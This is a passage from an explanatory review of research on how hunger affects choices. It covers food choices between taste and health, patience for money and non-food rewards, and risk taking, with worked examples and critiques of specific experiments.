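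This discounting can reverse Anna's choice even if her taste weight stays at 0.76. Suppose she spends three quarters of her time looking at the photographs and the rest looking at the labels. While she looks at a label, health pulls her towards the yoghurt with its full strength of 1.92. If it keeps 80% of that strength while she looks at a photograph, its average pull is 1.63, which is still more than the doughnut's 1.52 for taste. For simplicity, we leave taste at full strength throughout. If hunger cuts the 80% to 40%, the average pull of health falls to 1.06 and Anna chooses the doughnut.

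Eye tracking helps separate these two changes. If Anna cares less about health, a label will influence her less even while she is reading it, but if she only discounts what she isn't looking at, the label will have its full effect until she looks away. March and Gluth found signs of both, so hunger seems to have changed their participants' priorities as well as their use of information. They suggest that hungry people may be less able or willing to keep health in mind while looking at something tempting.

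The evidence for the second change is less secure because March and Gluth added separate discounts for taste and health only after a simpler version of their model had shown an effect of hunger on discounting. Reviewers praised the study's sample size and preregistered hypotheses, but new data would better test whether the effect is specific to health.

Hunger also changed where people looked. Participants always spent much more time looking at the photographs than at the labels, and hunger widened the gap. It also raised the share of time they spent looking at the tastier food by about one percentage point. March and Gluth call attention a "pivotal mediator" of hunger's effect, partly because the rest of the effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for looking time.

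It seems too strong to say that hunger changes food choices only by changing how long people look at each food. March and colleagues estimate that looking time accounted for about 30% of hunger's effect on choice, and the remaining 70% only just missed statistical significance. People may also look longer at a food because they are already inclined to choose it. March and colleagues cite a meta-analysis indicating that looking can influence choice, but it evidently isn't always enough. In choices about money, the same 70 people looked more at the tempting options when hungry but didn't choose them more often.

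### More important, or more delicious?

A higher weight on taste may mean that hungry people care more about taste, or it may mean that food seems tastier to them. March and Gluth's participants rated the foods afresh at each visit, so if Anna's doughnut went from 8 to 10, the change should appear in her ratings and not in the weight. But an 8 from a hungry person may stand for more pleasure than an 8 from a fed one. If hunger makes every difference in taste feel bigger but people still give the same ratings, the model will estimate a higher weight on taste, just as it would if they cared more about taste.

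Hunger may make food seem tastier by making its taste easier to imagine, which participants had to do when they judged food from photographs. Hames, McCormack and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the relationship between food-related mental imagery and appetite*, tested this with 59 people, once after an overnight fast and once after a breakfast that left them comfortably full. They looked at pictures of eight snacks for ten seconds each and imagined either the food's flavour or its feel in the mouth. They then rated how vivid the experience was and how easily and quickly it came.

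When people were hungry, they imagined flavours more vividly, easily and quickly. The difference for textures was smaller and could be due to chance. Hungry people also liked the foods more, but this explained only about a tenth of hunger's effect on imagination. The effect was small, about five points on a 100-point scale, and was measured by people's own reports, which they gave knowing whether they had eaten.

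Hames and colleagues did not ask participants to choose between foods, so we don't know whether the more vivid flavours would have affected their choices. Their second experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would. In it, 44 other people imagined eating a chocolate cookie 30 times. Their liking for the imagined cookies fell from 69 to 63 out of 100, but they rated real cookies as highly as before.

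*The psychological basis of reductions in food desire during satiety* tested the link between imagination and desire by giving people distracting tastes or smells while they rated how much they wanted snacks. The distractions should make a food's flavour harder to imagine. According to Hames and colleagues, they reduced desire by the same amount whether people were hungry or full. So imagining a flavour probably helps make food desirable, but it may not be why hungry people want food more.

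### How much of the effect is expectation?

People who have just drunk a large protein shake expect to feel full. The experiment with the glass of water gives an idea of how much that expectation could matter. All 255 women had fasted overnight and drank the same mineral water. One group was told that added ingredients would increase their hunger, and another was told that the ingredients would reduce it. A third group knew it was ordinary water. The women then decided how much they wanted to eat various snacks.

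The women who expected the water to reduce their hunger wanted the snacks less than both other groups did, and gave taste less weight. Those who expected it to make them hungrier wanted the snacks no more than the women who knew it was only water. So the effect seems to have come mostly from expecting to feel less hungry. This is a problem for March and Gluth, because their participants had good reason to expect the shake to reduce their hunger.

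In their defence, March and Gluth point out that their participants showed no initial lean, unlike the women in the water study. A difference between the tasks weakens this comparison. The women accepted or rejected one food at a time, so an expectation of hunger could push them towards accepting. March and Gluth's participants always had to choose one of two foods, so a general readiness to eat wouldn't favour either.

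Using sham nerve stimulation, Al-Awan and colleagues found no effect of expected hunger on food choice. However, people who expected less hunger chose the healthier food 49% of the time, against 42% for those who expected more. With about 42 people in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a real effect about as large as the one March and Gluth found for hunger itself. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of expectation.

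Expecting to feel full might influence food choices by changing how much attention people pay to food. Lanz, Hoffmann and Meissner (2024), in *Satiety-enhancing placebo intervention decreases selective attention to food cues*, gave 63 people a dummy capsule or no treatment. Selective attention to food was lower in those who believed the capsule would make them feel fuller. A change in where people look therefore doesn't prove that the body's need for food caused it.

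None of these experiments compared believing you have eaten with actually eating, so they can't show how much of hunger's effect comes from expectation. Researchers could test this more directly by giving people a filling shake one morning and a low-calorie shake with the same taste and texture on another, without telling them which was which. If people still chose tastier food after the low-calorie shake, knowing whether they had eaten breakfast couldn't explain the difference.

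## Does hunger make people less patient about things other than food?

Spillover is an effect of hunger on a choice that doesn't itself provide food. For example, hunger might push someone to take £13 today instead of £20 next month, even though she gives up £7 and stays hungry unless she spends the money on food. Much of the research on spillover concerns patience, because psychologists have a standard way to measure it.

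### Putting a number on patience

People usually value a reward less the later it comes, which psychologists call delay discounting. Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer (2024), in *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, describe the usual procedure. An experimenter offers $100 now or $100 in 30 days, and people generally take the money now. The experimenter then lowers the immediate amount step by step until the person would rather wait. Someone who takes $80 now but turns down $75 values the delayed $100 at about $77.50. Repeating this for other delays gives a curve of the reward's value against the delay, which tends to fall steeply at first and then flatten.

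A simple formula fits most of these curves fairly well:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay in days, and *V* is what the delayed reward is worth to the person today. The discount rate, *k*, is higher for less patient people. When *D* equals 1/*k*, the reward is worth half its full amount, so 1/*k* is its half-life.

Suppose Anna's half-life for money is 90 days after lunch and 40 days when she is hungry. After lunch, £20 in 30 days is worth 20/(1 + 30/90) = £15 to her. When she is hungry, it is worth 20/(1 + 30/40) = £11.43. If someone offers her £13 now or £20 in 30 days, she will wait for the £20 after lunch but take the £13 when she is hungry.

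According to Rasmussen and colleagues, people who discount one kind of reward steeply tend to discount others steeply too, and their discount rates stay relatively consistent over time. Experimenters can shift these rates, but usually by less than 0.2 standard deviations. People also discount food more steeply than money of the same value, even when experimenters haven't made them hungry.

Food is a poor test of whether hunger makes people impatient. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth three times as much to Anna when she is hungry, and she expects to be well fed next week. Even if she didn't mind waiting at all, she would be indifferent between three and a third bars now and ten bars in a week. The formula would give her a half-life of three and a half days, which looks like extreme impatience, when she only expects to want chocolate less next week. Money and non-food goods are a better test,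 because there is less reason to think hunger makes them worth more to her.

### Chocolate, money and music

Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested 50 people on two mornings about nine days apart. Participants fasted for ten hours before one session and ate within the two hours before the other. They chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one after a delay of an hour to a year. The larger reward was ten chocolate bars, £20 or 20 song downloads, all worth about the same.

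The songs were there because money can buy food. If hunger made people impatient for money, they might just want to buy lunch sooner, but a song download can't help with that. Skrynka and Vincent compared six models of what hunger might do to the discount rate for each reward:

| Model | Chocolate | Money | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | No change | No change | No change |
| In-domain only | Rises | No change | No change |
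| Monetary fungibility | Rises | Rises as much | No change |
| Negative spillover | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Spillover | Rises | Rises less | Rises less |
| State only | Rises | Rises as much | Rises as much |

There was some earlier evidence for each of these. For example, de Ridder and colleagues found that hungry people discounted money *less*. But their hungry group also discounted food less, which is hard to explain, and they compared different people instead of testing the same people twice.

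In Skrynka and Vincent's experiment, hunger increased discounting of all three rewards. The median half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its value, fell from 35 days to 3 for chocolate, from 90 to 40 for money, and from 40 to 12 for music. To someone with a half-life of 3 days, ten chocolate bars due in a month are worth less than one bar today.

The spillover model fitted best by a wide margin. Skrynka and Vincent estimate that the effect on money and music was about 25% of the effect on chocolate. This is a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which measures how many times larger *k* became. If hunger made *k* for chocolate 16 times larger, a quarter of that effect would make *k* for money twice as large, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. (The median half-lives suggest a spillover nearer 40%. The 25% is an average across participants, which probably explains the difference.)

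The music result matters most because it makes it unlikely that participants wanted money only to buy food. The spillover model's weight of 99% means that it did much better than the other five models, but doesn't rule out explanations that none of the six includes, such as participants guessing that hunger was supposed to make them impatient. The rewards were also imaginary, so participants lost nothing by answering impatiently. Rasmussen and colleagues say that real and imaginary money have given similar results in other studies, but those studies didn't test whether this holds for hungry people.

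The effects were also about three times the usual upper limit for attempts to change discounting, at 0.63 standard deviations for money and 0.62 for music. With 50 people, the estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could plausibly be as small as 0.24 and 0.22.

### Why would hunger affect songs?

Skrynka and Vincent suggest several explanations. The brain may be unable to adjust how it values one kind of reward without affecting others. Hunger may instead make an animal explore less and rely more on what it already knows, as it does in honeybees, which stick to known food sources when they are short of energy. Or getting something nice, even a song, may make hunger a little less unpleasant.

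They also cite evidence that hunger affects people's sense of time. If a month seems longer to a hungry person, any reward due in a month will lose value. That alone would affect chocolate, money and music equally. But chocolate is also worth more to a hungry person right now, so the two effects together could produce the pattern they found.

Unlike hunger, some kinds of deprivation probably don't make people less patient about other things. Skrynka and Vincent cite several studies in which smokers deprived of nicotine became more impatient for cigarettes but not for money. People dependent on opioids, however, became more impatient for both opioids and money during mild withdrawal.

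### Is low blood sugar to blame?

Another explanation for spillover is that hungry people have less self-control. Roy Baumeister's theory of *ego depletion* treats self-control as a limited resource that people use up by resisting temptation, and some researchers identified that resource with blood glucose. *Sweet Future* (Wang and Dvorak, 2010) found that people discounted delayed money less after a sugary soft drink. Wang and Dvorak thought of glucose as a gauge of the body's energy budget, but the result also fits the idea that sugar restores willpower.

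Orquin and Kurzban (2016) combined 42 studies in *A meta-analysis of blood glucose effects on human decision making* and found that low glucose made people more impatient for food and, to a lesser extent, for money. It also made them willing to pay more and work harder when food was involved, but less willing to do either in other situations. This pattern differs from what we would expect if glucose were fuel for self-control, because low glucose should then make people worse at anything that takes persistence or restraint.

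The increase in effort for food is the hardest result for the fuel theory to explain. People who have run low on willpower shouldn't persist longer at a task because it leads to food. *New review prompts a re-think* (Fradera, 2016) describes an alternative in which low glucose is a signal to give food priority. This would also explain why swishing a sugary drink around the mouth can affect performance before the drink provides any fuel.

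Fradera's conclusion that glucose may change decisions about food "but little else" seems too strong, because Orquin and Kurzban found effects outside food, including the small increase in impatience for money. They also found that low glucose made people rely more on intuition and less on deliberation, but only in situations unrelated to food. That result could support the fuel theory, although people saving their effort for finding food might behave the same way.

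Being less willing to pay for other things doesn't by itself make anyone impatient. If hunger made all money a tenth less appealing, Anna would care less about both the £13 and the £20, but she would still prefer the same one. Keramati and Gutkin's model predicts this kind of loss of interest when an animal strongly needs food. A higher discount rate is a separate effect, which makes the later reward lose more of its appeal than the sooner one.

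The evidence on glucose and self-control is weak. Vadillo and colleagues (2016) examined the published results and advised researchers and policymakers against drawing conclusions from them until there is better evidence. Fasting also does not make people more impulsive in every way. In *Short-Term Fasting Selectively Influences Impulsivity in Healthy Individuals*, people who had fasted for 20 hours were worse at holding back a response in a task that involved food, but they were less impulsive in another task, where they gathered more information before deciding.

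Glucose studies also can't show whether *hunger* makes people less patient about things other than food. Some of the studies in the meta-analysis measured blood glucose, while others gave people sugar solution or exposed them to food smells. Blood glucose is a poor guide to how hungry someone is, so a study could change glucose a lot without changing hunger much.

### Vouchers people could really win

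March and colleagues tested whether hunger also affected choices unrelated to food in the same 70 people who had chosen between tasty and healthy foods. On both visits, once hungry and once after the protein shake, the participants made 190 choices between a smaller book voucher sooner and a larger one up to six months later. In another 190 choices, they divided money between themselves and a charity they had picked. At each visit, the researchers picked one of these two tasks at random and carried out one of the participant's choices from it.

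March and colleagues predicted that hunger would make people choose tastier food, vouchers that arrived sooner and more money for themselves. Only the effect on food was statistically significant. The table shows their coefficients as changes in the odds of each choice, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Choice | Coefficient (standard error) | Change in odds when hungry | Range | *p* |
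|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastier food | 0.198 (0.099) | +22% | 0% to +48% | 0.049 |
| Sooner, smaller voucher | 0.188 (0.144) | +21% | −9% to +60% | 0.192 |
| More money for oneself | 0.175 (0.172) | +19% | −15% to +67% | 0.309 |

(The 22% for food is lower than the 31% from the food analysis earlier, probably because this model also takes account of where people looked.)

The table doesn't firmly support March and colleagues' conclusion that hunger affects choices about food but not choices about other things. The three coefficients are almost the same size, and differ mainly in that those outside food are less certain. The food result only just passed the usual cut-off of 0.05. Showing that hunger affects food choices *more* than voucher choices would require comparing the two effects, and they differ by only 0.01. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.34 either way if we treat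 the two estimates as independent, which is a simplification because they come from the same people.

The paper also prints positive coefficients for food and vouchers but negative test statistics, when the two should have the same sign. For the charity task, both are positive. The text says that hungry people chose tastier food, so the positive food coefficient is presumably right. But if the test statistics come from an analysis that coded the conditions the other way round, the charity effect would run opposite to the other two, with hungry people slightly more generous. The paper's figures alone don't show whether this happened, so it is safer to rely on the similar sizes of the three effects than on their apparently similar direction.

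The voucher task may not have been very sensitive to changes in patience. Participants were already very patient, and the model implies that a typical person took the sooner voucher only about 13 times in 100. A 21% rise in the odds would raise this to about 15. March and colleagues drew their pairs of vouchers at random, so many choices were probably easy for patient people, hungry or not. Skrynka and Vincent's computer adjusted each offer to the participant's earlier answers, which makes a small change in patience easier to detect. March and colleagues recommend an adaptive design for future studies.

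Other results from the experiment are mixed. Hungry participants didn't give more weight to delay. The paper's introduction describes them as looking more at tempting options in every task, but its results show no reliable difference in looking time outside the food task. Hunger did weaken people's initial lean towards the later voucher. In the evidence-accumulation model, the running total started closer to the middle, so it took less evidence to reach the impatient choice. March and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and they compared several parameters across three tasks, so it could be a chance finding. People whose food choices shifted more towards taste when they were hungry also tended to become less patient, as we would expect if hunger had some common effect on both.

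March and colleagues suggest two reasons why they might have missed a spillover. A carbohydrate meal might have contrasted more with fasting than their protein shake did, and the participants may not have cared enough about book vouchers and charity donations.

Their results conflict less with Skrynka and Vincent's than the two papers' conclusions suggest. The voucher effect is very roughly 0.16 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.08 to 0.39. Skrynka and Vincent's range for money starts at 0.24, so an effect of about 0.3 would be compatible with both experiments. A smaller effect, or none, seems more likely if participants' expectations influenced their answers to the imaginary questions. On current evidence, hunger may make people slightly less patient about money, but this effect is probably much smaller than its effect on patience for food.

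### Mealtimes and the body clock

In *Clocking Impulses*, a trial published in November 2026, Ryan and colleagues studied 28 women with overweight or obesity (average age 57). The women ate only between 8:00 and 16:00 for two weeks and only between 13:00 and 21:00 for another two, in random order with a two-week break in between. Khusainov, in the Russian outlet *Medical Insider*, reports that they made more "impulsive" choices about money after the early schedule, which might seem to be new evidence of spillover.

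However, the task didn't measure patience, because nobody had to wait for a larger reward. The women made 60 choices between a sure sum and an even chance of a larger or smaller one, and the researchers counted the gamble as the impulsive choice. The gamble wasn't always a bad deal, so choosing it wasn't necessarily a failure of self-control. The effect appeared in women with normal glucose metabolism, but the researchers couldn't confirm it in the 13 with impaired metabolism. With groups this small, that difference is hard to interpret.

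The trial also varied when people ate over two weeks, not how hungry they were when they made their choices. The women took both tests at 10:00 on an empty stomach. The main trial behind this analysis, *Intended isocaloric time-restricted eating shifts circadian clocks but does not improve cardiometabolic health* (2025), aimed to keep calories equal on the two schedules and found that mealtimes shifted the women's body clocks, so 10:00 was later in their body's day after the early schedule. Time of day may also affect patience. Kakoschke, Dickinson and Drummond (2025), in *The effects of sleep restriction and time of day on food-specific impulsivity*, found that people discounted more steeply at night than in the afternoon.

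Hunger could still have played a part. If the women kept to each schedule until the evening before the test, they had gone at least 18 hours without food after the early schedule and at least 13 after the late one. The early schedule had also got them used to eating from 8:00, so by 10:00 they were past their usual breakfast time, whereas on the late schedule their first meal was still three hours away. To separate hunger from the body clock, researchers could keep people on one schedule and test them at the same hour on two days, giving them breakfast on only one.

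## Does hunger make people take more risks?

The women's choices in the mealtime trial depended on their risk preference, meaning how much they liked a sure outcome compared with a gamble that had the same average payoff. Someone who would rather have £10 than an even chance of £20 or nothing is risk-averse, and someone who would rather gamble is risk-seeking. Researchers who expect hunger to change risk preference usually start from a theory about how animals look for food.

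### Gambling to survive the night

Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food by nightfall to live until morning. One bush always provides 8 units, and another provides 4 or 12 with equal chances. Both average 8, but the bird will starve if it goes to the reliable bush and has an even chance of surviving if it goes to the other, so it should gamble. A bird that needs only 6 units should choose the reliable bush, since 8 is enough and gambling would give it an even chance of starving.

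The biologist Stephens turned this reasoning into the *energy budget rule* in 1981. An animal should avoid risk when it is on course to meet its energy needs and seek risk when it isn't. If the bird needed 13 units, it would starve at either bush, and if it needed 3, it would survive at either. Its choice wouldn't matter in either case, so the rule doesn't mean that an animal should gamble more and more as it gets hungrier. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, Lim and colleagues have reformulated the rule so that animals become indifferent to risk at both extremes.

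Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger, by contrast, predicts that an animal should play safe however hungry it is. In the earlier example, the sure meal was worth 400 more than the gamble to an animal at an energy level of 40, and the gap is the same at a level of 80. The predictions differ because the budget rule has a threshold at which one more unit can determine whether the animal lives, while in Keramati and Gutkin's model each extra unit matters a little less than the one before.

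The first evidence for the budget rule came from experiments by Caraco and colleagues on yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds. One feeder always offered the same number of seeds, and the other offered a varying number with the same average. Birds that were getting enough energy preferred the steady feeder, while those getting too little preferred the variable one.

Later studies have given the rule much less support. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes the support from an extensive literature as weak. Some animals do the opposite of what the rule predicts. Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011), in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, gave mice one lever that always delivered a small reward and another that sometimes delivered a larger one. The mice were indifferent to risk when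 they had eaten normally, but avoided it when they were short of food or water. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable patches of food when the next patch was close, but not when it was far away. This partly fits the rule, since food is harder to get when patches are far apart, but the rats became indifferent to risk and never sought it.

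The rule is even harder to apply to people. Orquin, Christensen and Lagerkvist (2020), in *A meta-analytical and experimental examination of blood glucose effects on decision making*, point out that it assumes an animal will starve overnight if it doesn't find enough food that day, which is true of few species. It isn't true of Anna, whose body fat could last her for weeks, so skipping breakfast doesn't bring her close to starving. The rule could still matter if people have evolved a cruder tendency to gamble whenever they feel hungry, but that is a further assumption.

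### Lotteries before and after a meal

In *Metabolic State Alters Economic Decision Making under Risk in Humans*, Symmonds and colleagues tested 19 men after a 14-hour fast, just after a 2,066-calorie meal, and an hour later. The men chose one lottery from each of 200 pairs, with prizes of up to £100. In most pairs, the riskier lottery paid more on average.

When fasting, the men chose the riskier lottery 37.4% of the time. Just after the meal, they chose it 2.8 percentage points more often. An hour later, the difference from fasting was no longer significant. In the team's model, an even chance of £30 or nothing was worth about £8.45 to a fasting man and £9.40 to one who had just eaten. On average, hunger made these men slightly more cautious, contrary to the budget rule.

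Symmonds and colleagues nevertheless see their results as supporting foraging theory, mainly because of a correlation. The more a man's ghrelin had fallen an hour after the meal, the fewer risks he took compared with when he was fasting. They suggest that a large fall signals to the brain that the meal was big enough. They explain the extra risk-taking just after the meal by proposing that a full animal becomes indifferent to risk. But a theory that allows a meal to make people either bolder or more cautious is hard to refute, and the correlation comes from only 18 men.

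Because the experiment's results conflict, later researchers have cited it for opposite conclusions. Van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2023), in *Gambling on an empty stomach*, cite it as evidence that hunger increases risk taking, while *Short-Term Fasting Selectively Influences Impulsivity in Healthy Individuals* cites it as evidence that hunger reduces risk taking.

In *State Dependent Valuation*, Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013) found a small average effect in the direction the budget rule predicts. They tested 55 people once after a full meal and once after four hours without food or drink. Participants chose between a small sure reward and a stated chance of a larger one, with money, snacks or water as the reward. They then had to stay in the laboratory for two hours with only the food and water they had won, so the snacks mattered more than usual.

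People gambled 49% of the time when deprived and 45% when they had eaten. For money alone, the increase was only marginally significant. Levy and colleagues also fitted a utility function in which a prize of *x* dollars is worth *x* raised to the power α. If α is below 1, doubling a prize less than doubles its worth, so the person is risk-averse. For money, they estimated α at 0.59 after eating and 0.65 when deprived. By these estimates, an even chance of $50 or nothing was worth about $15.40 after eating and $17.20 when deprived, an increase of about 11%. Symmonds and colleagues found a change of almost exactly the same size in the opposite direction.

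### Do hungry people become more alike?

Levy and colleagues thought the small average change might hide larger changes in individuals. People who rarely gambled after eating gambled more when deprived, while those who often gambled after eating gambled less. According to their regression line, someone who gambled 20% of the time after eating would gamble about 36% of the time when deprived, and someone who gambled 80% of the time would drop to about 67%. They concluded that deprivation moves people towards the same moderate level of caution.

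But this pattern could appear even if hunger had no effect. People's choices vary from day to day, so some of those who gambled most after eating were probably bolder than usual that day. On another day they would tend to gamble less, hungry or not. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any study that groups people by a noisy first measurement and then measures how they change.

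Levy and colleagues had a sensible way to check for regression to the mean. If people's choices are equally variable on both days, regression to the mean changes who is at the extremes but leaves the overall spread the same. In their data, the spread was about a fifth narrower when people were deprived. That favours a real convergence, but their test overstates the strength of this evidence. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the data for each state and tested whether the two sets of resamples differed. With enough resamples, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. The convergence needs testing in new people, preferably with two fed sessions as well as a hungry one, to show how much people's choices change when their hunger doesn't.

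Shabat-Simon and colleagues, including Levy, used similar lotteries for money and chocolate. Their 46 participants took about as many risks after 12 hours without food as after breakfast. The researchers still concluded that hunger increases risk taking, based on an enzyme they measured in saliva. In the hungry session, people whose enzyme level rose less were more likely to accept a money lottery as its average payoff increased.

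This is weak evidence about hunger. Nobody ate in the hungry session, and the team attributes the enzyme's rise in that session to its daily rhythm, which they say is unrelated to hunger. So people whose enzyme rose less weren't necessarily hungrier. The enzyme also had no clear effect on gambles for chocolate, where we would most expect hunger to matter.

In *Short-Term Fasting Selectively Influences Impulsivity in Healthy Individuals*, Howard and colleagues used a longer fast of 20 hours. They recruited 33 women and had usable gambling data from 30. The women chose between an even chance of winning or losing 10 points and a second gamble, whose odds, possible win and possible loss varied. When the second gamble offered a high chance of winning, they took it 77% of the time when fasting and 78% when they had eaten. When it offered a low chance, they took it 18% of the time when fasting and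 14% when they had eaten. Neither difference was reliable. Fasting didn't make the women less patient about money either. Howard and colleagues suggest that the women may not have cared enough about points for hunger to change their choices.

### When people have to learn the odds

In those experiments, people could see the odds. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to learn from experience how risky something is, and hunger might affect that learning.

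de Ridder, Kroese and colleagues (2014), in *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks without knowing what each contains. Two decks pay €100 a card but have such heavy penalties that a player loses €250 over ten cards. The other two pay only €50 but have lighter penalties, so a player gains €250 over ten cards. Thirty students fasted overnight, and some of them ate breakfast before playing. In the last 60 draws, the hungry students took 33.4 cards from the good decks, compared with 25.9 for those who had eaten.

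The title overstates the result. Two of the four decks were good, so someone who drew at random would take, on average, 30 of those 60 cards from them. The hungry students took only slightly more than that, and the others took fewer. The good decks also had smaller wins and losses, so the hungry students may have learned better or may simply have been more cautious, but they didn't take more risks in either case.

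The second study was mainly about appetite, though it is often counted as evidence about hunger. Fifty women rated either how much they wanted some snacks or how expensive the snacks were. Those who rated how much they wanted them took more cards from the good decks (28.9 against 22.1), but they weren't significantly hungrier than the others. In the third study, 46 students pumped up a simulated balloon, earning money with each pump but losing it if the balloon burst. Hungry students took no more risks than those who had eaten breakfast. They were also more patient about large sums of money, which lost half their value to them after a delay of about 250 days, compared with 100 for those who had eaten. The two groups were about equally patient with small and medium sums.

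Another study of the card game, *Cross-species comparison of rodent and human decision-making in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Singh, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It pooled data from several experiments, treated three hours without food as a form of stress, and found that stress made people's choices worse. This is weaker evidence than testing the same people twice, because people in different experiments may differ in much more than when they last ate.

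van Swieten and colleagues tested the same 32 people on learned and stated risks, once after 14 hours without food and once after a full breakfast. In the learning task, participants discovered by trial and error how many points four symbols paid. Two symbols averaged 65 points and two averaged 35. In each pair, one symbol paid close to its average every time, while the other varied widely.

After breakfast, people preferred the symbol with the variable reward when both symbols gave high rewards. Hunger weakened this preference, but it made no clear difference when both symbols gave low rewards. Van Swieten and colleagues interpret this through foraging theory, in which a hungry animal should take the safe option if it provides enough food and gamble if it doesn't. Their results support only the first part of this prediction.

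The result may reflect what people learned rather than how much they liked risk. In the team's model, hungry people were slower to learn how much each symbol's payoff varied. If Anna hasn't noticed that one symbol's payoff varies more than another's, she has no reason to prefer either, whatever her attitude to risk. In the model, hunger also made people less sensitive to whether the symbols on offer were better or worse than average, which would be a change in how they chose.

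Hunger didn't affect which gambles people chose when they could see the odds, although it made them slower to decide. This suggests that hunger affects learned risks more than stated ones, but the two tasks differed in other ways. People could lose points on the stated gambles but not on the learning task's symbols, and they always did the learning task last. As with March and colleagues' food and voucher choices, only directly comparing hunger's effects on the two tasks could settle this.

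### Gambling for food

Most of these experiments used money or points, but the budget rule is about food. Orquin and colleagues compared these rewards with food in two experiments and a meta-analysis. In both experiments, people who had gone four hours without food drank either regular Sprite or sugar-free Sprite Zero. The drinks taste almost the same, so participants shouldn't have known which they had.

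The first experiment asked about 100 adults how much they would pay for snacks and toiletries, some of which carried a small risk of an allergic reaction. Having sugar didn't change how much this risk put people off. In the second, 150 students chose between gambles for M&Ms or shopping vouchers. All the gambles had the same average payoff, but some had bigger wins and losses. Students who had no sugar chose the riskier gamble 55.6% of the time for M&Ms, against 49.5% for those who had some. For vouchers, the figures were 53.7% and 50.7%. The overall effect could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.093), and the model that predicted choices best didn't distinguish M&Ms from vouchers.

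The meta-analysis covered 11 articles. Low blood glucose was associated with slightly more risk taking in decisions about food (correlation 0.135, plausible range 0.05 to 0.22). For other decisions, the correlation was −0.05 (range −0.14 to 0.04). Orquin and colleagues think the budget rule explains these results better than a rival theory in which low glucose makes people rely more on an emotional system that ignores probabilities. They interpret the rival theory as predicting more caution about both food and money.

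The food result depends on some studies that have little to do with the budget rule. One of the seven estimates comes from an experiment that exposed people to tempting food, and another measures whether hungry people cheated. These two effects are the largest of the seven. Combining the other five in the same way gives a correlation of about 0.08, with a range from −0.02 to 0.18. Two of those five come from the Sprite experiments, where the drinks didn't change how hungry people felt. So hungry people may be a little more willing to gamble for food, but very few experiments have tested this directly.

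### A test with brain scans

Geysen, Brands and colleagues (2026), in *Human risk taking and metabolic state*, expected hungry people to take more risks with money. They tested 37 men in the late afternoon, once about eight and a half hours after their last meal and once about two and a half hours after. The men made 96 choices between €20 for certain and a stated chance of a larger sum, up to €80. At an earlier visit, the researchers had found the sum at which each man was indifferent between gambling and taking the safe option. They set the offers around that sum, so a small change in risk preference could change many of the choices.

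The median man gambled 39% of the time when hungry and 45% when fed, the opposite of what Geysen and colleagues expected, but the difference wasn't reliable. The data were about three times as likely if hunger has no effect as if it has one. However, this comparison assumed that any effect was fairly likely to be large, so the result is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

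The team also fitted a model based on *prospect theory*, in which people don't treat probabilities at face value. A gamble is worth its prize multiplied by a decision weight:

weight = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

Here *p* is the probability of winning, δ is how attractive the person finds gambles in general, and γ is how strongly they respond to changes in probability. For an even chance, γ cancels out and the weight is δ/(δ + 1). The group's estimated δ was 0.35 when fed and 0.31 when hungry. An even chance of winning €80 would therefore be worth about €20.70 to a fed man and €18.90 to a hungry one, so only the fed man would prefer it to a sure €20.

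This shows how a small change could reverse a close choice, but the change may be due to chance. The plausible range for hunger's effect on δ was −0.19 to 0.03. At the top of that range, the same gamble would be worth about €22 to a hungry man, so hunger could still modestly increase risk taking.

Geysen and colleagues had usable brain scans from 26 of the men. Activity in several areas, including the one that contains the nucleus accumbens, rose with the value of the gamble, as in earlier studies. Hunger had no detectable effect on this signal. The team concedes that, with so few men, they could have missed a subtle difference.

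Ghrelin levels rose sharply during the fast, but men whose levels rose more didn't make reliably different choices. The researchers measured desacyl-ghrelin, which isn't the form that stimulates appetite, so their result doesn't rule out effects from the form that does. In earlier work they cite, that form made women less sensitive to losses, and gamblers with more of it kept playing longer while losing. In an exploratory analysis that accounted for hunger ratings, the men appeared slightly *less* attracted to risk while fasting.

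### Why do the results disagree?

| Experiment | People analysed | Time without food | Risk taking when hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmonds and colleagues | 19 men | 14 hours | Slightly lower than just after a meal |
| Levy and colleagues | 55 | 4 hours | Slightly higher |
| de Ridder and colleagues, cards | 30 | Overnight | Lower |
| de Ridder and colleagues, balloon | 46 | Overnight | No clear change |
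| Shabat-Simon and colleagues | 46 | 12 hours | No clear change on average |
| Howard and colleagues | 30 women | 20 hours | No clear change |
| van Swieten and colleagues, stated odds | 32 | 14 hours | No clear change |
| van Swieten and colleagues, learned odds | 32 | 14 hours | Lower when rewards were high |
| Geysen and colleagues | 37 men | 8.5 hours | No clear change |

The length of the fast doesn't explain the differences, since the one clear increase came after the shortest fast and the longest fast had no clear effect. Howard and colleagues suggest that men and women may respond differently, but the men in Geysen's study showed no clear effect either. What people had eaten before the fed session may matter more. Symmonds and colleagues found their effect only immediately after a very large meal, while the men in Geysen's study had last eaten more than two hours earlier. Being very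 full may affect choices in ways that being moderately hungry doesn't.

Geysen and colleagues suggest that hunger matters mainly when people have to learn the odds. That would explain several of the null results, but not why Levy and colleagues found an effect when the odds were stated, or why the balloon task showed no effect. Geysen and colleagues also say that hungry people often take more risks in learning tasks, but van Swieten's participants and de Ridder's card players took fewer.

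The type of reward could matter too, because money can't relieve hunger until the person spends it on food. The budget rule doesn't cover money that a hungry person can't spend until the experiment is over. Yet Levy and colleagues found effects of similar size for money and food, so their study gives little reason to think that using food would have changed the other results.

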